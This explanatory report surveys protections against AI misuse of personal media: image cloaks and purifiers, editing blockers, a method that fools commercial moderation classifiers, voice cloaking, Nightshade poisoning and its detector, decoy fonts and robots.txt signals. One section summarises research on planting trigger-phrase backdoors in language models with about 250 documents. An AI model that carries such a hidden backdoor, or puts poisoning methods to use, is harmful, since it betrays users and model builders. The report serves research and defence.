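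The comparison with virus scanners is only partly convincing, because an updated scanner can check every file still on the user's computer, while an updated cloak can't change copies that other people have already saved. Anyone with those copies still has the second-mover advantage. Replacing the pictures online protects only against people who arrive later and don't find the old versions in a web archive.

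Version 2.0 did not solve the problem. Hönig and colleagues tested it on the work of one contemporary cartoon-style artist and found that the perturbations were more visible, but the imitation after purification was still almost perfect. They saw the same pattern with the second version of Mist. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, which specifically resists Hönig and colleagues' method. The team's reply illustrates the new version's performance with sample images, which are weaker evidence than a rating study. Shan and colleagues have since released version 2.2 for Windows, but the only change their announcement mentions is support for newer graphics cards.

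A lot of art probably carries the older cloaks. According to VentureBeat, people had downloaded Glaze more than 2.3 million times by March 2024, before version 2.1 existed, but that figure doesn't show how many pictures those people posted. The Glaze Project describes the tool as a temporary measure until laws and regulations take effect. It also warns that Glaze gives little protection to styles that general models can already reproduce well, such as Van Gogh's or popular kinds of anime.

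### Why some works are harder to protect

Protection varies widely between artists, which averages don't show. After Glaze-protected pictures were purified by upscaling, one contemporary artist in the Hönig study had a style score of 30% and another had 58%. The researchers noticed that the best-protected artists tended to be those whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. They also pointed out that artists cannot find out how vulnerable they are.

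Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, examined this variation on a much larger scale. They took 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, and protected each one with six methods at nine strengths. Glaze was not among the methods. Each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by up to 2 at the weakest strength and up to 18 at the strongest. They trained a model on each protected picture alone and compared its output with that of a model trained on the clean version.

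Two of their three scores measure style, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the third measures image quality. Suppose an automated measure puts similarity to the original artwork at 0.8 for the imitation made from the clean picture, and at 0.4 for images from a general model that was not trained on that picture. If the imitation made from the protected picture reaches 0.6, the cloak has removed half of what the imitator gained from training, and the style score is 0.5. Five raters helped to set a threshold at which about half of the generated images no longer showed the style or were too distorted to use.

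The same method at the same strength protected some works well and others hardly at all. Protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs on the same artwork. In one extreme case, two pictures with similar texture and equally visible cloaks scored 0.95 and 0.02. Works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. The differences remained when the researchers trained a model on several works by one artist, so a large portfolio does not even them out.

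A protection tool normally uses one setting for every picture. When Kang and colleagues did the same, with a limit on the average visible change, about 18% of works fell short of the threshold on each of the two style scores. Among the quarter of works that needed the strongest protection, 48% fell short on one score and 49% on the other. The works that were easiest to protect received stronger and more visible cloaks than they needed.

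An artist can't easily tell which group a picture belongs to. Works with complex texture were harder to protect on average, but so were pictures from a collection with many flat designs and modern digital works. The explanation Hönig and colleagues suggested doesn't account for these results either, because the style scores already adjust for how well the model imitates the clean picture. According to the Glaze Project, detailed work loses more of its style when an imitator purifies the files. The same picture could therefore be hard both to cloak and to purify.

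### Predicting protection before posting

The direct way to check a cloak is to protect the picture, train a model on it and look at the results. This takes a powerful graphics card and more computing than the protection itself. Kang and colleagues built a tool called PATINA that estimates the result instead. It measures properties of the artwork, such as texture and colour, applies one short trial cloak and records how ready-made models respond to it. An artwork that is hard to protect with one method tends to be hard to protect with the others, so this one trial is enough to predict the score for all 54 combinations of method and strength. PATINA then recommends the weakest combination predicted to reach the level the artist has chosen.

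This takes about 28% as much computing as training one imitation model, while testing every combination directly would take as much as training about 72. At the same average visibility as the single setting, PATINA reduced the share of the hardest works that fell below the threshold from almost half to 3% on one style score and 5% on the other. The cloaking methods were unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from matching them to each picture.

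The predictions are sometimes wrong. In a separate test, the researchers checked finished cloaks with a slightly more informed version of the predictor, and 12–13% of the works predicted to pass fell short. Even a real training run gave a false pass in almost 10% of cases, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

Strong purification leaves far fewer effective cloaks to choose from. When Kang and colleagues used the upscaling method from the Hönig study, only about half of the works passed the threshold, even with the best single method at full strength. PATINA can't fix this, but it can warn the artist when it predicts that every available cloak will fail. On one style score, it issued a warning for 48% of the works. Of these, 33% passed at full strength, compared with 74% of the works without a warning.

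Such a warning is useful because the artist can still choose to post a small version of the piece, show it only to clients, or accept the risk for the sake of publicity. More than 80% of the artists in the Glaze survey already used watermarks or low-resolution copies, so this kind of compromise is familiar. But about a quarter of the works that received no warning still failed.

The threshold is also low, since up to half of the generated images may still be usable and an imitator can discard the rest. With a stricter threshold, at which about 80% of the images fail, 23% of works did not meet it on one style score, even with PATINA's choices and no purification.

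The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from 2022. Kang and colleagues also tried two related models and found similar differences between works, but newer generators such as Flux and Qwen-Image have a different design. Newer editing models often get past protections made for older ones, and the researchers leave open whether their findings apply to these newer models. PATINA can learn to predict the effect of a new purification method only after somebody has tested that method on enough pictures, so artists can't use it to anticipate future methods.

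## Protecting photos and voices from manipulation

Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth are meant to disrupt training, but current image editors can alter a person's photo without training on it. They need only one photo and a typed instruction, so a tool that protects against them has to disrupt an already trained model while it is running.

### From PhotoGuard to one-photo editors

In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues designed PhotoGuard for Stable Diffusion 1.5. To edit part of a photo with that model, a person supplied the photo, a prompt and a mask marking which areas to change. In one example, the mask preserved the heads of two men watching tennis, and the model redrew the rest to fit the prompt "A photo of two men in a wedding".

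PhotoGuard comes in two versions. The simpler one targets the encoder E and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z‖², with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i,

where z is the latent of a plain grey image. The model then works from something close to a grey square, although people still see the photo. It still follows the prompt, so the two men came out in wedding suits, but with visible flaws. The other version chooses δ so that the finished edit turns grey. This spoiled the edits more thoroughly, but the full calculation needed more memory than a 40 GB graphics card had, so the researchers simplified it.

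*JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) showed that ordinary JPEG compression, at a quality setting between 95% and 85%, removed enough of the encoder version's perturbation for edits to work again.

Newer editors such as FLUX.2 don't need a mask. They refer back to the source photo throughout the editing process, so they can take a person from one photo and put them in an unrelated scene. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, call this open-frame editing, and use closed-frame editing for changes within the original scene. They recalculated PhotoGuard's encoder perturbation for FLUX.2 and found that it still blocked most edits, but with about four times as much visible distortion as their own tool.

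A perturbation works much less well against models it wasn't calculated for. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested pictures protected against Stable Diffusion 1.5 on five current systems, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Image. All five edited the protected pictures about as well as clean ones, though the paper supports this with example images, not a measured success rate.

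### How VETO scatters an editor's attention

FLUX.2 turns a photo into *tokens*, each a list of numbers describing one small patch. Another set of tokens, the canvas, starts as noise and gradually becomes the new picture. At every step the model calculates *attention weights*, which set how much information each canvas token takes from each patch of the photo. To reproduce an eye, a canvas token has to put most of its weight on the patches that show the eye.

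VETO alters the photo so that these weights spread out. It measures the spread by entropy,

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the weight on patch j. Suppose a photo had only four patches. If a canvas token put 0.97 of its weight on one patch and 0.01 on each of the others, H would be about 0.17. With 0.25 on each, H would be 1.39, the maximum, and the token would receive a blend of all four patches, with no clear eye. The photo's tokens also take information from the canvas, so VETO maximises the entropy in both directions.

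An earlier tool, DeContext, instead reduces the total weight on the photo, but the remaining weight can still fall on the most informative patches. When Grebe and colleagues used DeContext's objective in VETO, the share of successful edits rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and by 19 on FIBO-Edit, another editor.

The person protecting a photo can't know what instruction someone will type later, so VETO calculates the perturbation with an empty instruction and uses a noisy copy of the photo in place of the editor's unfinished image. It needs access to the editor's internals, so it works only for open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models are an important target because people who run them on their own computers can avoid a company's moderation. The calculation takes about 70 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card.

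### The VetoBench results

To test the tool, Grebe and colleagues assembled VetoBench, a set of 300 editing tasks. A third are general edits, a third would defame the person shown, and a third add graphic violence. Each group is split evenly between closed-frame and open-frame tasks. The source pictures are AI-generated, so no real people appear in the fakes. An AI model judged whether each edit followed the instruction, kept the person recognisable and looked convincing, and human raters checked the results.

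VETO reduced the share of successful edits on FLUX.2 from 81% to 3.3% while changing no colour value by more than 4 out of 255. Human raters judged 89% of edits successful without VETO and 4% with it. FIBO-Edit was harder to disrupt. Even with changes of up to 12, its success rate fell from 58% to 10%.

The FLUX.2 perturbations also worked, without being recalculated, on four variants of the model, including a faster version, one adapted to a painter's style and a smaller related model. Between 1.3% and 6% of edits to protected pictures succeeded on these variants, compared with 67–77% for unprotected pictures. This matters because people often run modified copies of popular models. Allowing five attempts at each edit helped only a little, with at least one succeeding in 7.3% of cases.

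These figures may understate the remaining danger to people like the girls in the Pennsylvania case. VetoBench has no category for sexual images, and it counts an edit with obvious flaws as a failed edit, even though a crude fake can still humiliate the person in it.

### Compression and purification

The 3.3% figure also applies only if the protected file reaches the editor unchanged, and social networks usually compress and resize uploads. Grebe and colleagues tested such changes, then tried to make VETO more resistant to them by calculating each perturbation on the original photo and on randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies. The table shows the success rate of FLUX.2 edits as a percentage of the rate for unprotected pictures processed the same way.

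| Processing before the edit | Standard VETO, changes up to 4 | Hardened, up to 8 | Hardened, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Cropping | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resizing | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| Compression, then resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| Purification with GridPure | 98% | 94% | 53% |

Standard VETO gives a photo almost no protection once a social network has processed it. Hardening helps, but edits still succeed at 55% of the unprotected rate after the photo is compressed and then resized. The strongest setting protects far better but causes about eight times as much visible distortion as standard VETO. Someone might accept that distortion for one sensitive picture but probably not for a whole family album.

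GridPure, the purification method in the last row, uses a diffusion model to clean a picture patch by patch. *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, which came out before VETO, shows that a more effective method can be easy to build. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an image model related to FLUX.2 to redraw a noisy picture without the noise. This took about 2,000 public images and four hours on a consumer graphics card. The resulting purifier, EditorClean, takes about a minute per picture and needs no information about how the user protected it.

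Researchers tested a purifier, which is meant to remove such protection, on 2,100 editing tasks with six protection tools, including PhotoGuard and Mist. They compared edits of protected pictures with edits of the clean originals, using a similarity score in decibels. A higher score meant that the protection disrupted the edit less. For AdvPaint, the most disruptive of the six, purification raised the score from 13.8 to 19.4. Clean pictures put through the same purifier scored 19.6, so hardly any protection remained. PhotoGuard held up somewhat better, with its score rising from 14.7 to 17.5.

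Zhao and colleagues explain that a mismatch between models is more damaging in image editing than in face recognition. A perturbation that fails against one face-recognition model stays in the file and may still work against another. An image editor redraws the picture, so if the perturbation doesn't affect that editor, the new copy no longer contains it and anyone can edit the copy with any model. This adds to the second-mover advantage, since one person can purify a photo and pass it to others who lack the skill. The researchers recommend treating perturbations as one layer of defence, alongside records of where images come from and enforcement by platforms.

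An attacker doesn't need to purify a protected image if a clean copy exists. *BlurGuard* (2025), which presents a method for making image perturbations harder to remove, concedes that a protected version is useless once an unprotected one is public. For a schoolgirl, the unprotected image could be a yearbook scan or a friend's snapshot.

### Making a hosted service refuse

The most capable image editors run on company servers, so users can't inspect them to calculate a VETO perturbation. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) targets the moderation system instead. Before a service such as GPT-Image edits a picture, a classifier checks the upload for prohibited content. MIRAGE perturbs an innocent photo so that the classifier misclassifies it as pornography and the service refuses to edit it, whatever the instruction.

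The companies' classifiers are secret too, so Mirage uses eight public models as surrogates. Most of them turn pictures and text into comparable embeddings. Mirage takes a small set T of sexually explicit images and descriptions and looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise the sum over models i of the average, over t in T, of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(t)), with |δ| ≤ ε.

Fᵢ is the embedding from model i, and the cosine is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions. The software also applies this objective to random patches of the photo, because the surrogate models were built for small images and would otherwise miss fine detail in large ones.

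With colour changes of up to 16, GPT-Image refused to edit any of the 148 test pictures, while Grok refused 94% and Gemini 88.5%. Older tools, including PhotoGuard, spoiled at most 14% of edits on any of the three services. In a smaller test on 48 photos of people, all three services still refused every picture after compression, resizing or a simulated screenshot. A crop like the one social networks use for previews reduced refusals to 73–77%. Fainter changes were less reliable. With changes of up to 4, GPT-Image refused half the photos and Gemini 17%.

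A determined person can get around this, most simply by using an editor that has no moderation. Cleaning the photo beforehand with a local model lowered the refusal rate to 56–78%. Using some of the same public models to push the photo's embedding away from the explicit examples lowered it to 6–11%, although this spoiled many of the GPT-Image edits that got through.

Mirage therefore works only if the service checks uploads, refuses those its classifier flags, and keeps using a classifier that the perturbation can fool. Nasery and colleagues saw Grok's refusal rate change markedly between early and mid-June 2026, apparently because of an unannounced update. They expect companies to keep their filters strict because wrongly refusing a harmless edit costs less than a lawsuit over a harmful one. If so, Mirage's effectiveness depends partly on the law. An app designed to undress people in photos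 has no reason to run such a filter, so its victims would need other protection, such as a platform's duty to remove intimate images.

A social network that scans uploads with a similar classifier might also block the user's disguised holiday photo as pornography, a risk the tests did not cover. Disguising one picture takes 15 minutes on a professional graphics card.

### Cloaking a voice

Voice cloning has developed in the same direction as image editing, and a current system needs only a few seconds of speech and no fine-tuning. Its *speaker encoder* reduces the recording to an embedding of the person's voice, and a generator then speaks any text in that voice. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which scammers posing as a company's chief financial officer persuaded an employee to transfer $25 million.

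AntiFake, released in 2023, adds faint noise to a recording so that a voice-cloning system's encoder produces the wrong embedding. *De-AntiFake* tested this protection by cloning 25 people's voices with six systems and checking the results with two speaker-verification programs, which judge whether two recordings come from the same person. The test included only sentences whose clones had fooled at least one program when made from unprotected speech. With AntiFake, an average of 15–16% of clones passed, but 33–46% passed on the two cloning systems that the noise had not been calculated for.

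The researchers then purified the recordings. The best existing method raised the pass rate to 40–45% but left the speech muffled. Their own method adds a repair step, which uses a transcript to identify the speech sound at each moment and restores the detail that purification blurred. This raised the pass rate to 66–76%. In a listening test with 20 people, clones made from purified recordings also sounded more like the real speaker. When the team used another protection tool to design the perturbation with full knowledge of the purifier, and tested it on one cloning system, more than 80% of clones still passed one of the programs.

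*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) presents a newer tool that is faster than AntiFake and sounds better. Louder sounds mask quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so the tool places most of the perturbation where the speech should hide it. Protecting a sentence takes 1–4 seconds, compared with 38–58 for AntiFake at its normal setting. On one cloning system, a verification program rejected 98.8% of the clones, and at least 91% after each of four simple audio operations such as filtering. On another system, the three verification programs used in the study rejected only 43–68%. Against ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose model the tool could not access, the rejection rate was 71.5%. AntiFake reached 81.8% there, but its recordings scored 2.3 out of 5 for predicted sound quality, compared with 3.4 for the new tool.

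Xu did not test the purification methods that had defeated AntiFake, so the 91% figure is little guide to how the defence would perform against a determined opponent. Such tests are becoming more common. *RVCBench* (2026), a set of tests for voice-cloning systems, includes protected recordings that a denoiser has cleaned. Software rejection is also an imperfect measure of protection against fraud, since a worried parent on the phone may accept a voice that a verification program would reject.

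Both voice studies assume that the person making the clone has only recordings the speaker published. But a scammer who phones the speaker and records the call gets several seconds of unprotected speech.

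## Poisoning training data

A cloak is meant to protect the user's own files, whereas poisoning aims to make unauthorised copying expensive, either by damaging a model trained on the copies or by forcing the model's builder to check everything it collects. Poisoning may give the user no direct protection. It would not have helped the girls in Pennsylvania or the woman from the running club, because nobody needed to train a model on their pictures.

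### How Nightshade breaks a word

The team that developed Glaze also built Nightshade. Nightshade targets the general model that a company trains on millions of scraped pictures, only a few of which are poisoned, whereas Glaze disrupts fine-tuning on one artist's work.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog photo with an accurate caption. The program adds a perturbation that moves the photo's features close to those of a typical cat picture. The calculation resembles Glaze's, with the cat picture in place of the restyled artwork. People still see a dog, so the caption still fits. But a generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat, and eventually draws cats when people ask for dogs.

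This takes fewer pictures than the size of the datasets suggests, because only the clean pictures of dogs and related things counteract the poisoned ones. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns each appear in under 0.04% of the captions. Clean pictures also vary a lot, so they shift the model in slightly different directions during training, while the poisoned ones all shift it in the same direction.

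The researchers tested Nightshade on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and updated three finished models, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures. About 100 poisoned pictures per word were enough to make each model draw the wrong thing. Ordinary mislabelled pictures had the same effect, but it took 500 to 1,000 of them. When the researchers calculated the poison on a different model from the one they meant to damage, 200 poisoned pictures still gave a success rate of at least 72%.

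The damage also spread to related words. Poisoning "dog" spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so a builder could not fix the problem by rewording prompts. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled requests for the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy painter, but not requests for the style of Van Gogh. When the team poisoned 250 words in Stable Diffusion XL with 100 pictures each, the model did worse than a generator from 2017, even on untargeted subjects.

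An update of 100,000 pictures contains only about 100 clean examples of a word that appears in 0.1% of captions, as "dog" does, so 100 poisoned pictures amount to roughly one for every new clean one. Poisoning 250 words took 25,000 pictures, a quarter of the number in the update. The result is still striking, because the models had already learned each concept from nearly a million clean pictures on average. But a builder who trains from scratch on a huge dataset is harder to disrupt. Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the clean data, at about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. The table applies that rate to LAION-Aesthetic.

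| Concept | Related pictures in the dataset | Poisoned pictures needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Anime | 216,000 | 4,320 |
| Dragon | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Portrait | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

These estimates are rough because the 2% rate comes from a much smaller model. They suggest that one illustrator could not spoil "dragon", but 250 illustrators with 50 pictures each might, if they agreed on the word and the model's builder collected all their pictures.

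### LightShed and the case for deterrence

Shan and colleagues also tested countermeasures against their own poisoned pictures. A filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught only 47% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Replacing every caption with a software-generated one barely reduced the damage.

Anyone can download Nightshade, so in *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to make poisoned pictures and trained a system to recognise the traces these tools leave. The system can extract the perturbation from a new picture and remove it. In their tests, it detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and did not flag any clean ones. It also recognised pictures altered by other tools.

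This is the same second-mover advantage that defeated the face cloaks, except that poison can do damage before anybody builds a detector for it. A builder who discovers poison only after training can't easily remove it from a large model, and Shan and colleagues say the main alternative is to go back to an older version. With a system like LightShed, a builder can clean the pictures before training.

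The researchers say they want to help artists. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi of the Technical University of Darmstadt calls the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses", and Foerster says that artists must know they are still at risk. According to the LightShed project page, the team releases its code only on request and for research. This keeps the code from casual users, but a large company could probably build its own version from the published method.

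The 2023 Nightshade paper presents the tool as a deterrent for builders who ignore opt-out signals. It argues that a builder would have to check millions or billions of pictures to detect the poisoned ones, and that if the builder then discards them, Nightshade has worked as a "do-not-train" filter. This is a good reply to a system that only detects poison. It is weaker against LightShed, which also repairs the pictures so that the builder can train on them. The artist has then added just the cost of cleaning, which deters a builder only if it exceeds what the pictures are worth.

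### Small doses in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues found that a large training set protects text models from poisoning less than researchers had assumed (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They added documents to the training data that were meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

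A single blogger who wanted to protest could produce 250 documents, but the poisoned models behaved normally unless the trigger appeared, and ordinary users would have no reason to type it. The poison did not remove anyone's writing from the models or make them less useful for everyday questions. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so the poison did not have to get past a scraper or a quality filter. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

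Souly and colleagues study poisoning as a security threat and call for better defences. Companies have strong reasons to build them, because a criminal could use a hidden trigger to make a model obey harmful requests. A filter designed to stop criminals may also remove the protesters' documents.

### How many people must take part

Nightshade needed more poison as the clean data grew, but the language-model attack did not. A theory of collective action helps to explain the difference. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, ask how many people must change their data in a coordinated way before a company's model learns what they want it to learn. Their model is a classifier, which sorts items into categories. Members of the group add a signal to their data, such as a rare symbol, and attach the label they want the classifier to connect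 with it. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives the result in its simplest form:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · ξ.

Here α is the share of people who take part, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. S is the group's success rate, meaning how often the classifier gives the desired label to an item with the signal. The group's items all carry the signal and make up a fraction α of the data. Other people's items with the signal make up at most (1 − α)ξ of the data and may point to another label. The group succeeds when α is much larger than (1 − α)ξ.

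Suppose a freelancing site has 100,000 profiles, and one ordinary profile in 1,000 already contains the symbol, so ξ = 0.001. If 1,000 freelancers take part, α = 0.01 and

S ≥ 1 − (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.001 = 0.901.

The classifier will then give the desired label to at least 90% of the profiles that carry the symbol. If the symbol were ten times as common, the formula would guarantee the same 1,000 people a success rate of only 1%. Guaranteeing 90% would take about 9,100 participants.

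The formula assumes that the company's classifier fits the data perfectly and that participants can change their labels as well as their text. Hardt and colleagues corrected their treatment of imperfect classifiers in 2024, but the correction does not affect this simple case.

Similar reasoning applies to generators, although they are not classifiers. Almost nobody else uses a secret trigger phrase, so ξ is close to zero and there is hardly any clean data to outweigh. Poison aimed at common words such as "dog" and "portrait" has to outweigh everyone else's pictures. Protesters who want the public to notice the damage must target common words, which requires the most participants.

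Hardt and colleagues tested the theory in more than 2,000 training runs on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, which a language model sorted by skill. When the group could change both text and labels, it succeeded with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the training data. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés in the chosen category and still could not reliably control the model's first choice. Artists who write their own captions are closer to the first situation, while writers are usually closer to the second because nobody asks them to label their posts.

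Later work has made the theory more precise and more realistic. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) derives stronger guarantees and concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) examine separate campaigns that target the same system, and *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the analysis to several groups and noisy data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train with differential privacy, which is meant to protect individuals by limiting how much any one person's data can influence a model. This also limits what each protester contributes.

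These studies show more about the effects of altered data than about how people would organise to alter it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes how music fans could promote a song by changing their playlists together, but leaves the app that would organise them to future work.

Persuading people to join may be the hardest part. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs each person c, that members receive a benefit S, and that people who stay out still receive a fraction γ of it. A self-interested person joins only if

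S > c / (1 − γ).

If c is 0.1 and outsiders get half the benefit, S must be above 0.2. If outsiders get 95% of the benefit, S would have to be above 2, but it can't exceed 1. Deterrence looks more like the second case, because if poisoning made AI companies more careful, artists who had never used Nightshade would gain almost as much as those who had. People may still join out of anger or solidarity, which the formula leaves out.

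### Decoy fonts and crawler traps

Because writers can't hide a perturbation in plain text, they can instead exploit the difference between a web page's code and what appears on the screen. In the summer of 2026, the Brazilian design studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype released ShieldFont, a free font that does this. The font displays the original words to human readers, while a scraper that copies the page's code gets decoy words in their place. In Ars Technica's *The web's newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026), the designers say they want to provide "a practical opt-out" and to disrupt what scrapers collect when they ignore it.

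ShieldFont replaces about a quarter of the words with others that have the same grammatical role, because AI companies discard text that looks like nonsense. The result can still be odd, as in the *Live demo*, where a sample blog post mentions "every walk that dubbed into a overview".

TechSpot reports the studio's own tests with FineWeb-Edu, a filter used to assemble a large public training dataset. Only about one in ten of the passages that originally passed the filter still passed with the decoys. The factual claim had changed in 55.8% of shielded passages. If the two results are independent, only about 6% of the originally acceptable passages would both enter the dataset and contain a false claim. With a filter like this, ShieldFont therefore mostly keeps text out of the dataset, which suits a writer who wants to opt out but does little to poison a model.

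The designers told Creative Bloq that the font is "not unbreakable" (*Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI*). A scraper's operator can work out which words the font swaps, or read a screenshot with text-recognition software. The designers hope that doing this for every site would be too slow and costly for mass scraping. Other designers have copied the approach. *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots* (Foley, 2026) describes Sans AI, which looks like the typewriter font Courier but turns into nonsense when scraped.

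A crawler trap, or tarpit, wastes a crawler's time by generating pages whose links lead only to more generated pages. A crawler that follows them collects worthless text and may never reach the end. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, mentions a trap called Nepenthes. It also reports that most AI crawlers try to pass as ordinary readers with web browsers, which makes any defence aimed at crawlers difficult. A trap may therefore miss some of them, and it can catch a search engine's crawler that the site's owner wanted to admit. The owner also pays to serve the useless pages. To reach a training set, the generated text must get past the same kind of filter that rejected most of ShieldFont's decoys.

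### Effects on models in public use

Shan, Souly and their colleagues measured damage in models they had trained, updated or fine-tuned themselves, with poison they had added. It is much harder to find out whether protesters' files have harmed a commercial model. Companies rarely publish their training data, and an image generator may draw dogs badly for many other reasons. Protesters also can't compare versions of the model trained with and without the suspect files, as its builder could.

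Download counts are a poor substitute for such a test. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, and the University of Cambridge puts total downloads of Nightshade and Glaze at almost nine million. As with Glaze alone, these figures don't show how many altered pictures people posted, or how many of those an AI developer collected or failed to clean. An artist who uses Nightshade therefore has no way to tell whether it is an effective protest or a waste of time.

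### Harm to other people

If poisoning works, it harms the builder and also gives worse results to everyone who uses the model, including people who had nothing to do with the scraping. In the Nightshade tests, prompts that used the artist Michael Whelan's name stopped working properly even though nobody had targeted it. An artist who objects to imitation might welcome that, but one who had licensed their style to the company would not. Poisoned files can also reach builders who respect opt-out signals, for instance when somebody reposts a picture on a site that permits scraping.

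If large amounts of ShieldFont's decoy text did get into a chatbot's training data, the chatbot could repeat the false claims to people who trust it. A wrong fact in a fluent sentence is harder to notice than a picture of a cat in place of a dog.

ShieldFont can harm blind readers even if no company trains on the text. Screen readers read aloud from a page's code, so they speak the font's decoy words. The developers have added a trial feature that offers these readers the real text. Their demo page asks anyone using a screen reader, custom font or translator to uncover the text first, which requires JavaScript. This puts extra work on disabled people and readers of other languages. Search engines that index the code will also store the wrong words. Reece (2026) calls the font "very clever" but objects that "we shouldn't make the web worse to combat AI".

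Mislabelled pictures cause a similar problem, because blind people rely on alt text to learn what a picture shows. Shan and colleagues write that false alt text generally should not affect normal users, whose browsers display it only when a picture fails to load. Nightshade itself does not mislead blind people in this way, because its captions remain accurate.

### Legal risk to the user

Someone who poisons data may also break the law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. It defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. A model builder could argue that poisoning its training data is an offence under the Act, particularly if the person responsible had announced a plan to ruin the model.

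The user's best defence is that they altered their own picture, posted it on their own page and sent it to nobody, and that the builder chose to take it. This defence is strongest for an artist who marks their site as closed to AI training and uses Nightshade only on their own work. It is weaker for someone who targets a particular company or plants false documents on other people's sites, which may also break those sites' rules. ShieldFont users could face a separate complaint if the law requires their site to be accessible to disabled people. The outcome would depend on the country and the facts, and even an artist with a good defence might struggle to pay for a lawyer.

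## Opt-out signals and blocking crawlers

Cloaks and poison take effect only after somebody has copied a file, whereas opt-out signals and blocking are meant to prevent the copying.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The oldest signal, robots.txt, dates from 1994, when site owners mainly wanted to keep crawlers from overloading their servers. It sits at the top level of a website, and an illustrator's might look like this:

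```
User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
```

A crawler that follows the protocol downloads this file first and looks for its own name, the *user agent* it sends with every request. Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's search engine, may read everything. GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, which belongs to the public web archive Common Crawl, may read nothing. The asterisk covers every crawler the file doesn't name, and those must stay out of the clients folder.

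*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a crawler ignores the asterisk group if it finds its own name in robots.txt. Googlebot may therefore read the clients folder, which the illustrator probably didn't intend. When two rules for the same crawler conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer path. If a site has no robots.txt, everything is open to crawlers.

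The original robots.txt format can't express "index my pages but don't train on them". AI companies have partly solved this by giving crawlers different names for different jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for pages that a person asks the chatbot to open. Google offers Google-Extended, a name that no crawler uses. Disallowing it tells Google that some of its AI models may not use the pages Googlebot collects. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google decides what this covers and can change it.

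Site owners have to keep track of all these names. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) notes that they can exclude a crawler they have never heard of only by disallowing every crawler. The rules are requests and, according to the protocol's official specification, "are not a form of access authorization".

### Newer signals

DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, introduced the NoAI tag, which site owners can add to a page's code to ask crawlers not to use the page for AI training. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found it on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites.

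The company Spawning created ai.txt, a file that a model builder's software is supposed to read when it downloads a picture. Some datasets, including LAION, contain only links to pictures, which each builder must download. An artist who adds ai.txt today could therefore, in principle, keep a picture from a builder who starts work tomorrow with an old list of links.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets owners reserve their rights over text and data mining, the European legal term for automated analysis of large collections. The owner can put the reservation in a separate file, in the page's code, or in the header that the server sends with each page. The protocol is rarely used. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) searched millions of sites in five countries and found TDMRep opt-out files on no more than 173 domains in any one country.

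Content Signals come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. They add a line to robots.txt that lets a site state separate preferences for different uses of its content. For example, "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" allows search but not AI training.

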